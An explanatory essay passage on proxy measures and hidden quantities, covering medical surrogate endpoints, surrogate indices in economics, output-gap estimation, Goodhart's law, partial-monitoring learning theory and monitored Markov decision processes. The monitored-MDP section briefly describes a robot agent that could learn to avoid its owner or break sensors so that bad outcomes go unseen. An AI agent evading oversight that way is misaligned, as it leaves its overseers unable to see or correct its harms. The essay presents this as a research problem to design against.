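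The remaining drugs may still have some benefit. A trial designed around progression may be too small to detect a modest effect on deaths, and patients in the comparison group often take the new drug once their cancer grows, which reduces the difference in survival. Trials that used survival as a main outcome also had modest results. In the gastrointestinal survey, the median gain in those trials was 2.1 months, and only 12 of the 39 found better quality of life.

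Outside cancer, evidence linking surrogates to patients' outcomes is often missing. Joshua Wallach and colleagues looked for such evidence on 37 surrogates that the FDA lists for 32 chronic diseases. MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals* reports that, for 59% of the surrogates, they found no meta-analysis of trials testing the link. Few of the meta-analyses they did find gave strong evidence of a link.

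Regulators still rely heavily on surrogates. Under *accelerated approval*, the FDA allows a drug onto the market based on a surrogate and expects further trials to confirm the benefit. But RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a 2026 study of adult cancer drugs that found that most approvals over two decades were regular ones that extended a drug's uses based on surrogates. In England, the agency that decides which treatments the health service should fund considered 37 surrogates in 18 cancer appraisals, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*. Some were surrogates for other surrogates. In one lung cancer appraisal, the absence of visible cancer after treatment stood in for time without a relapse or other setback, which stood in for survival.

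The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* leaves out surrogates that supported an accelerated approval if later trials failed to show the expected benefit. The surrogates on the list are therefore a poor basis for judging surrogates in general.

### The case for surrogates

Substitute outcomes have worked best in HIV. Researchers measure viral load, the amount of the virus in a patient's blood, and a drug combination that keeps it very low for a year also prevents AIDS and death. Something close to Prentice's criterion is plausible here because the virus destroys the immune system and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying. Trials and large follow-up studies confirmed the link between viral load and these outcomes. US deaths from HIV fell by more than half between 1995 and 1997, as combination therapy came into use. If regulators had required every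 later drug to show an effect on deaths, trials would have had to be very large or give some patients inferior treatment.

CD4 immune cell count, an earlier HIV surrogate, was less reliable than viral load. In the Concorde trial, which reported its main results in 1994, patients who began taking the drug zidovudine early had higher CD4 counts than patients who waited, but they did not live longer. Both surrogates had a biological rationale and correlated strongly with survival, but there was more evidence that treatments which improved viral load also improved patients' outcomes.

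The FDA is similarly careful with bone density. For osteoporosis in men, it accepts bone density as a main endpoint once a drug has been shown to prevent new spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. By then, researchers have already counted fractures in people taking the drug, so they only have to assume that men and women respond alike. That is a much weaker assumption than that any drug that increases bone density will prevent fractures.

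Delaying approval of an effective drug also leads to deaths. Suppose a surrogate allows approval two years earlier, and 100,000 patients a year would take the drug. If the drug reduces mortality from 9% to 6%, early approval saves about 6,000 lives. If it raises mortality to 12%, early approval causes about 6,000 deaths. Because the possible gain and loss are equal, a regulator concerned only with deaths should approve early whenever the surrogate is more likely to be right than wrong, provided that a trial counting deaths continues and a bad result leads to withdrawal. The German review cites evidence that the time saved is fairly limited in practice, which would reduce both the possible gain and the possible loss.

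### A dispute over a lung cancer drug

Ivonescimab is an antibody that blocks two proteins, one that restrains immune cells and one that helps tumours grow blood vessels. In the HARMONi trial, Summit Therapeutics tested it together with chemotherapy in patients who had a form of lung cancer with mutations in the EGFR gene. Their disease had worsened after treatment with a targeted drug.

In May 2025, Summit announced that the combination had roughly halved the rate of progression or death compared with chemotherapy alone (hazard ratio 0.52). The hazard ratio for death was 0.79, which just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Summit also disclosed that the FDA had said a statistically significant survival benefit would be necessary for approval, but the company applied anyway. In August 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on cancer trials in general, recommending analysing survival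 in randomized trials to check for harm even when survival was not the main outcome.

The FDA rejected the application in November 2026 (The Cancer Letter, *FDA rejects ivonescimab regimen for patients with NSCLC*, 2026). According to Summit, the agency concluded that slowing the disease by a little over two months was not enough on its own to show that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks (Gardner, *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*, 2026).

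Summit's argument is reasonable. A hazard ratio of 0.79 is a better guess than 1, and missing the significance threshold is not evidence that the drug does nothing for survival. The FDA has also given regular approval to many cancer drugs because they slowed progression. But progression matters as evidence mainly because survival takes longer to measure, and HARMONi had measured survival. The drug had a large effect on progression and a smaller, less certain benefit for survival, the outcome that progression was supposed to predict.

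## Hidden quantities and substitute outcomes in economics

Researchers learned by counting deaths that suppressing irregular heartbeats did not save lives. Economists can likewise find out whether job training raises employment over nine years, but they have to wait that long for the answer, which is too late for many decisions. Central banks want to know how much an economy can produce without overheating, but nobody ever observes that quantity, so new data can only replace one estimate of it with another.

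### Predicting an outcome that has not arrived yet

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes into one prediction of a long-term outcome. Their method needs two sets of data. An experimental sample records who received a treatment and what happened to everyone soon afterwards. An observational sample records the short-term and long-term outcomes of other people, and need not record whether they were treated. The method has three steps:

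1. In the observational sample, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term outcomes and people's background characteristics. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Use the model to calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group.

Suppose smaller classes raise pupils' mathematics scores by 4 points and their reading scores by 2. In older school records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. The method then predicts that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

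This calculation is correct only under three assumptions. People in the experiment must receive the treatment at random, or for reasons the researchers can adjust for. *Surrogacy*, which is Prentice's criterion from medicine applied to all the short-term outcomes together, requires that the treatment affect graduation only through the two scores. *Comparability* requires that pupils with the same scores and background have the same chance of graduating in both samples. If smaller classes also made pupils more persistent, and persistence helped them graduate without raising their scores, surrogacy would fail. Researchers could not detect this from the two samples, because neither records both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

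### The test on California's job-training programme

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a California programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a randomized experiment compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 who were not eligible for its extra services. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

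The researchers then set aside the long-term results from Riverside and tried to predict them. Their observational sample was 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and their short-term outcomes were employment, earnings and welfare receipt. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate, which assumes that the programme's average effect on employment so far will continue.

| Quarters of data used | Naive estimate (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
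|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters the index was close to the nine-year result, while the naive estimate was almost twice as large. Riverside's programme encouraged people to take any job they could find, and its large early effect faded. The index allowed for some fading because early jobs in the other three places had only partly predicted later employment.

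With one quarter of data, however, the estimate from the index was 1.1 points, and its standard error was only 0.3. An economist who relied on it would have been confident in a figure far below the true one, because the standard error reflects chance variation in the samples and doesn't account for the possibility that the assumptions are false.

Because Athey and colleagues had the missing results, they could test the assumptions. Among people with the same first-quarter outcomes, the long-term employment rate was 5.2 percentage points higher for those in the programme, so one quarter of data clearly did not satisfy surrogacy. With six quarters the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Comparability failed even with six quarters, because the employment rate in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than among similar people elsewhere, and the difference was statistically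 significant. This may have had little effect on the estimate, because a gap that is the same for treated and untreated people cancels out when the method subtracts one group's outcomes from the other's.

Six quarters of data could show whether the programme helped or harmed only if the researchers assumed both surrogacy and comparability. If they dropped only surrogacy, the effect could have been anything from −18.6 to +12.4 points. If they dropped only comparability, it could have been anything from −7.6 to +19.4 points.

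### How the surrogate index has performed since

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated this exercise with nine randomized trials in development economics. The programmes included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and the long-term outcomes came 5 to 20 years later. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the short-term surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped. Its standard errors were about half those from the actual long-term outcomes.

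Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound. But an average error does not guarantee that this bound holds for any particular programme, and a programme with delayed harms could do worse than its index. They also found no sign that the index was less biased when its model predicted long-term outcomes more accurately in the observational data. A model can predict very well who will be employed and still be wrong about a programme's effect on employment.

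Companies have more opportunities to check whether short-term data predict long-term effects, because they run thousands of experiments. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue once the index included more than a month of data. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, summarize a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. They cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, in which two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months of data 95% of the time. Most participants thought short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. However, two months is a short period for judging long-term effects. Platforms also often end experiments with bad early results, so they seldom learn whether those results would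 have reversed.

The failures mostly involve indices that researchers fitted to observational data. In a 21-month experiment, the internet radio company Pandora varied how many advertisements listeners heard. Sigerson and colleagues report that various observational methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and sometimes the wrong sign. Listeners who hear few advertisements can differ from others in many ways that also affect how long they stay.

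*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses this problem of hidden common causes. Motivated people may find work sooner and also earn more ten years later. An index fitted to their records would attribute earnings caused by motivation to the early job, and so overrate a programme that pushes less motivated people into early jobs. The paper instead uses two imperfect measures of the hidden trait, such as test scores from before the training and a survey from after it. As with several imperfect medical tests, the method works only if the measures relate to the trait and to the outcomes in particular ways. For example, the survey answers must not help predict long-term earnings once the trait, the background characteristics and the short-term employment history are known.

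Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, study how conclusions change when surrogacy fails. According to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), treatments in practice commonly affect the outcome through channels that bypass the surrogate.

Athey and colleagues hope that economists will build a library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that a new training programme could use one that worked for earlier programmes. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) cautions that an index that predicts accurately in one experiment may not do so in others. A library with many trials of each kind of programme would help to check this, as the trial-level studies of cancer drugs do, but it would need many more long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces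 a well-run long-term experiment for checking a surrogate.

### Inferring the output gap and the natural rate of interest

The *output gap* is the difference between what an economy produces and its potential output, roughly what it could sustain without inflation rising. A positive gap means that the economy is overheating. Statisticians measure actual output, though imperfectly, but no survey measures potential output. Economists therefore infer it from a model. A simplified version of the models that central banks and researchers use has four equations:

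- *q*ₜ = *μ*ₜ + *z*ₜ
- *μ*ₜ = *μ*ₜ₋₁ + *δ* + a random shock
- *z*ₜ = *ρ*₁*z*ₜ₋₁ + *ρ*₂*z*ₜ₋₂ + a random shock
- change in inflation = *φ*₁ + *φ*₂*z*ₜ + a random shock

Here *q* is the logarithm of output in quarter *t*, *μ* is the logarithm of potential output and *z* is the gap. The first equation alone cannot determine the gap, because any value of *z* fits if *μ* makes up the difference. In the second and third, potential output grows at a steady average rate, with shocks that have lasting effects, while the gap fades over time. The fourth is a *Phillips curve*, which links the gap to inflation.

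Suppose an estimate from output data alone puts the gap at zero, give or take 2 percentage points. Inflation then rises by 0.5 points more than expected. If *φ*₂ is 0.25, a gap of 2% would explain the rise, but other shocks also move inflation, so this figure too might be uncertain by 2 points. The model then weights the two figures equally and estimates a gap of 1%. This estimate will be wrong if *φ*₂ or the assumed size of the shocks is wrong.

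The *natural rate of interest* is the short-term interest rate, after subtracting inflation, at which the economy would produce its potential output with steady inflation. Economists can estimate it by adding an equation for how interest rates affect the gap:

next gap = *ρ* × current gap − *a* × (actual real rate − natural rate)

If the gap goes from 0 to 0.5% while the real interest rate is 1%, and *a* is 0.25, the natural rate must be 3%. But if the gap actually stayed at 0, the natural rate was 1%, so an error of half a point in one hidden quantity produces an error of two points in the other. Thomas Laubach and John Williams published the best-known model of this type in 2003 and found its estimates very imprecise.

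### What hindsight does to the estimates

Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, took eight methods of estimating the US output gap and calculated the estimate each would have produced in every quarter from the mid-1960s to 1997, using only the data published by that quarter. They compared these real-time estimates with "final" ones based on data available in early 2000.

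The revisions were about as large as the gaps. With five of the eight methods, the real-time and final estimates had opposite signs more than 40% of the time, so one indicated an overheating economy and the other an underused one. Even a high correlation between the two estimates didn't always make the real-time ones reliable. For the method that fits a straight line through the logarithm of output, the correlation was 0.89, but the signs differed almost half the time. This happened because the real-time estimates rose and fell with the final ones but were persistently off in level.

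Corrections to published output figures explained only a minor part of the revisions to output gap estimates. Most came from later quarters of data. When output falls by 3%, it may be temporarily below potential, or potential itself may have fallen permanently. The data fit both explanations at first, and only the following years show whether output returns to its old path. Adding inflation to the models did not make the estimates more reliable in practice, because the extra equation added parameters whose estimates also changed as data accumulated.

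The true gap is not known even in hindsight. Orphanides and van Norden point out that if revisions improve the estimates, the size of the revisions is only a lower limit on the real-time error, because the final estimates have errors too. For two of their models, the 95% range around the final estimate included zero in virtually every quarter from 1966 to 1997, so those estimates did not establish whether the economy was above or below its potential.

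Estimates have not clearly become much better since. Rochelle Edge and Jeremy Rudd reported in 2016 that the Federal Reserve's real-time estimates had become more reliable after the mid-1990s. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* finds a much smaller improvement when it compares the real-time estimates with later ones that take account of the 2008 financial crisis, so the measured reliability depends on which estimates are treated as final. The tendency to underestimate the gap had disappeared, but the revisions were still as large as the gap.

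The natural rate is similarly uncertain. In December 2024, Federal Reserve policymakers' estimates of the long-run interest rate ranged from 2.4% to 3.9%. Subtracting their 2% inflation target gives a natural rate between 0.4% and 1.9%.

Policymakers may be able to use uncertain estimates if they know how uncertain they are. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* argues similarly that an inaccurate single figure can still belong to an informative range. The ranges also need checking, which is harder for the output gap than for inflation because the gap is never observed. Anyone can check a forecaster's 95% ranges for inflation by counting how often inflation falls inside them. For the output gap, Orphanides and van Norden could only count how often later estimates fell inside the ranges, and for two of their four models with such ranges, the revisions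 were larger than the ranges implied.

### Interest rates in the 1970s

Central banks use these estimates to set interest rates. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a rule that many of them consult:

interest rate = inflation + 2 + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The first 2 is an assumed natural rate and the second is an inflation target. With inflation at 4% and no output gap, the rule gives a recommended interest rate of 7%. If the central bank believes that output is 10% below potential, the recommended rate falls to 2%.

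Taylor applied the rule to revised data for the 1970s and concluded that it would have produced higher interest rates than the Federal Reserve set, and that these might have prevented the decade's high inflation. Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, repeated the calculation with the figures published at the time and got rates close to those the Federal Reserve chose.

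The difference came mostly from the gap. Judged by later figures, the official estimate was about 2 points too low in 1969 and more than 10 points too low by 1975. The 1975 error alone would lower the recommended interest rate by over 5 percentage points. Officials had based potential output on the rapid growth of the 1950s and 1960s. In 1970 they assumed that it was growing by 4.3% a year, but actual output grew by an average of 2.8% a year from 1970 to 1998. An error of 1.5 points a year adds up to about 7.5% of output after five years. Officials also assumed that unemployment could safely fall to 4%, but later estimates for the period were about 6%. By their rule of thumb, each point of unemployment corresponded to three points of output, so this assumption could account for 6 points of error.

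Orphanides shows that policymakers who followed a sensible rule could have made the same mistakes, but this doesn't prove that bad gap estimates caused the inflation. Oil and food prices also rose sharply, and other economists put more weight on officials' belief that monetary policy had little to do with inflation. These explanations are compatible, because officials who believed the gap was large and negative had reason to blame rising prices on something other than excess demand.

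The error lasted so long because officials had no published figure for the true output gap to check their estimates against. An inflation forecast can soon be checked, because the US government publishes a figure for consumer prices every month. Rising inflation was evidence against a large negative gap, but anyone who believed in the gap could attribute the rise to oil prices. Officials did lower their estimate of potential growth, to 4% in 1974 and 3% by 1979, but each revision came years late.

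### Does the gap improve inflation forecasts?

A practical economist might reply that the true value of the gap doesn't matter. If including the gap in a model makes its inflation forecasts better, the estimate has earned its place, and inflation data can test that. Orphanides and van Norden (2003), in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, carried out this test with twelve ways of estimating the gap. They forecast inflation over the coming year from past inflation and past gaps:

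future inflation = *α* + Σ*β*ᵢ × past inflation + Σ*γ*ᵢ × past gaps + error

*The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates* tested how well measures of the output gap predict inflation. Many of the measures seemed quite useful when the test used final estimates and fitted the equation to the whole period. When the test used only the estimates and data available at the time of each forecast, the gap's predictive power was "mostly illusory", and forecasts that included the gap were often less accurate than forecasts that ignored it. A later version of the paper used milder language, saying that forecasts with real-time estimates "do not perform nearly as well". Other researchers had reached similar results for unemployment.

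Either version weakens the practical reply, at least for these methods and this period. But even accurate forecasts would not have validated the estimates of the gap. If every estimate were 2 points too low, fitting the equation would raise *α* by 2 × Σ*γ*ᵢ and leave every inflation forecast unchanged, but Taylor's rule would recommend an interest rate one point too low. An economist can avoid this ambiguity by defining the gap as zero at the level of output that keeps inflation steady, which means assuming a value for *α*. Inflation data can then help to locate that level, but only if the Phillips curve is correct.

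A central bank that cared only about inflation could perhaps manage without estimating the output gap, the difference between the economy's actual and potential output. The Federal Reserve also has an employment goal, so the gap matters to it directly as well as for forecasting.

### When a proxy becomes a target

Proxies create new problems when a government, a company or a central bank tries to improve the proxy itself, rather than just using it to estimate or predict something. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, described the problem in 1975. The Bank had relied on a statistical relationship between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates. After the Bank changed the rules for bank lending in 1971, the amount of money grew much faster than this relationship implied. Goodhart concluded that such relationships usually break down "once pressure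 is placed upon" them by someone trying to control the economy.

Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the regularities Goodhart had in mind can be real, not coincidental, but depend on the institutions in place when statisticians collected the data. From 1973 the Bank of England at times penalized banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded partly by helping firms to borrow directly from investors through bills, which the main money statistics did not count. Measured money grew more slowly, but firms still had the credit to spend. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people have since applied the law well beyond monetary policy.

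In 1976 Robert Lucas made a related criticism of the models that governments used to compare policies. People base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Suppose output rises above potential only when inflation is higher than people expect:

output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years inflation averages 2%, and people expect 2%. In the occasional year when inflation is 4%, output is 1% above potential. A government that sees these data might aim for 4% inflation every year and expect a permanent 1% gain in output. Once people expect 4%, the gain disappears. In the old data, "higher inflation raises output" and "unexpected inflation raises output" were observationally equivalent, because expectations had never changed. They became distinguishable only after the government acted on the first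 hypothesis and expectations rose.

Goodhart's and Lucas's arguments imply that the comparability assumption behind a surrogate index can fail because someone uses the index. One participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave an example. Suppose past experiments show that changes that bring users back after 7 days also tend to keep them for 60 days. A team could then send everyone a notification every seventh day. The 7-day figure would rise, but the notifications might not give anyone a reason to stay for 60 days.

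Facebook measured something similar in a randomized experiment. For a random group of users, it removed some of the quality terms from the formula that ranks posts. The terms with the biggest impact penalized clickbait and pages made mainly to show advertisements. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts. After two years, Sigerson and colleagues report, they were less active than users who had kept the full formula. A team rewarded for one-month activity would have removed the quality terms for everyone. Facebook made both measurements itself, and the experiment does not show whether the users were better off, because it measured only their activity.

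In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a new test and offered schools cash rewards for better results. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders' average reading score on this test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, an enormous gain for two years. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that carried no rewards for schools, provides an outside check. Over the same period, the average reading score of Kentucky's fourth-graders on the federal test went from 213 to 212. That test is also only a proxy for how well children read, but Kentucky's schools had no reason to prepare pupils for it.

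## Learning to act when the payoff is not shown

A central bank has to set an interest rate every few weeks without ever seeing the output gap. *Partial monitoring* is the branch of learning theory that studies problems like this, in which an agent acts repeatedly without seeing the loss from each action. Researchers measure the agent's success by its *regret*, or how much worse it has done than the best policy it could have followed. In some of these problems the agent learns almost as fast as if it saw every loss, but there are others where no amount of experience helps.

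### The spam filter game

In each round of a partial monitoring game, the learner picks an action and the world produces an outcome. A *loss matrix* L gives the loss for each action under each outcome, and a *feedback matrix* Φ gives the symbol the learner sees. The learner knows both matrices from the start but never sees the outcomes or its own losses. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) uses a simplified spam filter as an example.

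| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if genuine | Feedback if spam | Feedback if genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File in spam folder | 0 | 1 | nothing | nothing |
| File in inbox | 1 | 0 | nothing | nothing |
| Ask the user | *c* | *c* | "spam" | "genuine" |

The learner loses 1 for filing a message wrongly and *c* for asking the user. If a share *p* of messages is spam, the average loss per message is 1 − *p* for the spam folder, *p* for the inbox and *c* for asking. The regret after *n* messages is the learner's total loss minus the total loss from always taking the best single action.

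To find the best action, the learner has to compare losses that it never sees. It can do this if it has a *witness function* for each pair of actions. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation*, define this as a function *w* that gives a number for each action and symbol, such that for every outcome *o*:

L(*a*, *o*) − L(*b*, *o*) = Σ *w*(*k*, Φ(*k*, *o*)), summed over all actions *k*

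The left side is the hidden difference between the losses of actions *a* and *b*. The right side uses only symbols that the learner could see. A game is *globally observable* if every pair of actions has a witness function.

For the spam folder and the inbox, the difference in loss is −1 if the message is spam and +1 if it is genuine. A witness function can therefore give −1 to the answer "spam", +1 to the answer "genuine" and 0 to everything else. Suppose the learner asks about a random 10% of messages. It scores each answer at ten times these values and every other message at 0, so that the answers make up for the messages it didn't ask about. If 30% of messages are spam, the average score is 0.1 × (0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10) = 0.4. This is the true difference between the average losses, which are 0.7 for the spam folder and 0.3 for the inbox.

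### Why the price of asking matters

Global observability means that the learner can get the information it needs, but it may incur large losses to do so. How large depends on which actions are *neighbours*, meaning that the ranges in which they are best share a boundary. With *c* = 0.3, the inbox is the best choice when less than 30% of messages are spam, the spam folder is best above 70%, and asking is best in between. Asking is therefore a neighbour of both filing actions, but the filing actions are not neighbours of each other.

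A game is *locally observable* if every pair of neighbours has a witness function that uses only feedback from those two actions, or from other actions that are also best wherever both of them are. The spam game with *c* = 0.3 is locally observable because each pair of neighbours includes asking, which reveals the label.

With *c* = 0.6, asking is never the best choice, since one of the two filing actions always has an average loss of at most 0.5. The spam folder and the inbox are now neighbours, with their boundary at 50%, and neither gives feedback. The game is still globally observable but no longer locally observable.

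Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that every finite game falls into one of four classes. The table gives the lowest regret that a learner can guarantee, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Condition | Regret after *n* rounds | For a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is always best | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | √*n* | 1,000 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | *n*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
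| Hopeless | Not globally observable | *n* | 1,000,000 |

The spam game is easy when *c* is above 0 and at most 1/2, and hard when *c* is above 1/2. When asking is free (*c* = 0), the learner can ask every time and have no regret.

*An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* (Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári, 2012) explains the √*n*. Suppose *c* is 0.3 and the spam rate is slightly below 30%, so the inbox is better than asking by a small amount *δ*. The learner needs about 1/*δ*² questions to discover this, but each question adds only *δ* to the regret, so together they add about 1/*δ*. The regret also can't exceed *δn*, which is the regret from asking every time. The smaller of 1/*δ* and *δn* is never more than √*n*.

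In the hard game, asking a question always loses at least 0.1 more than the better filing action, even when the learner is very unsure which action that is. After *m* questions, the learner knows the spam rate to within about 1/√*m*. If the true rate is near 50%, it may still pick the wrong folder and lose about that much on each message. Its regret over *n* messages is then roughly 0.1*m* + *n*/√*m*. For a million messages, this is 100 + 31,600 with 1,000 questions, 30,000 + 1,800 with 300,000 questions, and 3,000 + 5,800 with 30,000 questions, which is close to the best number. The best number of questions and the resulting regret both grow as *n*^(2/3).

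These are worst cases, and a hard game can be much easier in practice. If 80% of messages are spam, the learner can tell after a few dozen questions that most of them are, and stop asking. Bartók and colleagues designed an algorithm that limits how often it takes high-loss actions just to get information. Its regret grows only as √*n* when the outcomes stay in such a favourable region, and it doesn't need to be told beforehand that they will.

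### Removing the option to ask

Now suppose the filter cannot query anyone. Neither filing action gives any feedback, so no witness function exists and the game is hopeless. The proof uses only two possible worlds, one where 90% of messages are spam and one where 10% are. The filter receives the same observations in both, so on average it sends the same share *f* of messages to the spam folder in each.

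- If 90% are spam, the spam folder is the best choice, and each message sent to the inbox adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the expected regret. The total is 0.8 × (1 − *f*) × *n*.
- If 10% are spam, each message sent to the spam folder adds 0.8, for a total of 0.8 × *f* × *n*.

The two totals add up to 0.8*n*, so at least one of them is 0.4*n* or more, and no method can guarantee an expected regret below 0.4*n*. A filter that tosses a coin for each message has an expected regret of exactly 0.4*n* in both worlds, even though it files no better after a million messages than it did at the start.

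Like the hypotheses that divided the two physicians, these worlds are observationally equivalent but require different actions. Hidden variables do no harm when the same action is best under every hypothesis that fits the data. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that in some easy games the learner cannot estimate the loss of any action, only the differences between actions. For example, if a mail server sometimes delays all messages by an hour whatever the filter does, the filter doesn't need to learn about the delays. An agent with a hidden outcome variable can therefore learn to act well without learning how good the outcomes are.

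### Choosing between two language models

Balagopalan and colleagues apply the theory to a service that answers questions with a cheap, weak language model and an expensive, strong one. The weak model drafts an answer, and the service either sends it to the user or pays 1 to get the strong model's answer. Sending a wrong answer counts as a loss of more than 1, say 5. The service finds out whether the weak model was right only when it pays for the strong one.

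This game is easy for the same reason as the spam game with a small penalty for asking. Paying for the strong model is the best choice whenever the weak model is wrong more than 20% of the time, so the action that gives information is one of the two that can be best. The service can also use features of each question, such as the weak model's uncertainty, to decide when to pay. Balagopalan and colleagues explain that the easy and hard rates still hold when the learner has such side information. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) describes the same three rates for a version in which actions have features and losses depend linearly on them.

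The routing game assumes that the strong model is always right. If both models make the same mistake, the loss matrix counts the shared answer as correct, so the service could have very low regret in the game while regularly misleading its users. The theory takes the two matrices as given, and the learner cannot check the loss matrix because it never observes a loss.

### Worlds with changing states

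*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extended the study of hidden payoffs to worlds where actions have lasting effects, unlike message filing, where filing one message does not affect the next. The paper's example is a household robot that gets rewards from its owner and from sensors in the home. If the robot spills water, it then has to deal with a wet floor. When the owner is out and no sensor is nearby, the robot gets no feedback, but a spill is still bad.

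A *monitored Markov decision process* has two parts, an environment and a *monitor*. The environment has states that change in response to the agent's actions, and it generates a reward for each action. The monitor, such as a sensor that the agent can switch on, has its own states and actions. It determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward or only a blank. The agent aims to maximize its total reward, including rewards it doesn't see, minus any penalties for monitoring.

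When the robot sees a blank, the actual reward may not be zero. If the robot treated blanks as zero, an unseen spill would seem better than a seen one, and the robot would have a reason to avoid its owner or break the sensors. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested the opposite case, in which most of the visible rewards were good. Their simulated robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant and could give up 0.2 to see its reward. A version that counted blanks as zero valued a monitored watering at 0.8 and an unmonitored one at 0, and it ended up always using monitoring. A version that learned to predict rewards from the ones it had seen soon stopped using monitoring but still watered the plants.

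That method works when the agent can sometimes see the reward for every action in every state. But in the earlier example of the snake, the gold and the treasure chest, the agent can never see what lies to the left. Kazemipour and colleagues define the set of *indistinguishable* worlds as those that share the same states, actions, transition probabilities and monitor, and differ only in rewards that the agent can never see. This set contains only the true world if the agent can eventually see every reward, but if one reward is always hidden, it contains a world for every value that reward could have.

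The researchers then choose the worst world in the set, in which every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value. The best policy for that world is called *minimax-optimal*. Lowering a reward never raises any policy's total, so this world is the worst for every policy. The minimax-optimal policy therefore has the highest total the agent can guarantee. In the snake example, this policy takes the agent up to the gold.

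### How an agent can find the cautious policy

Learning algorithms often explore by being optimistic. They add a bonus, typically *β*/√*N*, to each action's estimated reward, where *N* is the number of times the agent has seen that action's reward and *β* is a constant. Rarely tried actions get a large bonus, so the agent tries them, *N* grows and the bonus shrinks. This fails for a reward that the agent can never see, because *N* stays at zero and the bonus never shrinks. The agent would keep returning to the action forever without learning its reward.

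Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm has three parts:

1. It estimates the environment's rewards, the monitor's rewards and the transition probabilities, and adds a separate bonus for its uncertainty about each.
2. If it has never seen the reward for some action in some state, it assumes that the reward is the lowest possible one.
3. In some episodes it ignores the usual goal and tries only to see rewards that it has never seen before.

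Without the third part, the second would stop the agent from trying things. The agent could give up on a reward that is merely hard to see, such as one that a faulty sensor shows one time in twenty. In the exploring episodes, the agent gets credit for a high estimate of the chance that trying again will reveal the reward. After *N* failures this estimate is 1 − e^(−*b*/*N*), where *b* is a constant. If *b* is 3, the estimate is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. In the experiments, the number of exploring episodes grew as the logarithm of the total, so the agent spent a shrinking share of its episodes looking for rewards that might not be visible at all.

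The researchers proved that, with high probability, the agent does more than *ε* worse than the minimax-optimal policy on only a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is:

|S| × |A| × H / (*ε*³ × (1 − *γ*)⁵ × *ρ*)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and *γ* is the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. The new term, *ρ*, is the smallest nonzero probability of observing a reward. A sensor that works 5% of the time makes the limit 20 times larger than one that always works. Kazemipour and colleagues showed in a simpler setting that no algorithm can substantially improve on this dependence on *ρ*.

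They also tested the algorithm on small grid worlds. In one, a treasure chest is worth 1, gold bars are worth 0.1 and a snake is worth −10. Stepping on certain squares also brings a penalty of 10 that the agent never sees. The new algorithm learned to avoid those squares and reach the chest, even with a monitor that showed rewards only 5% of the time. The best earlier algorithm kept stepping on them because it started with random guesses about their value that were never corrected. Across 48 test worlds, the new algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in the other five.

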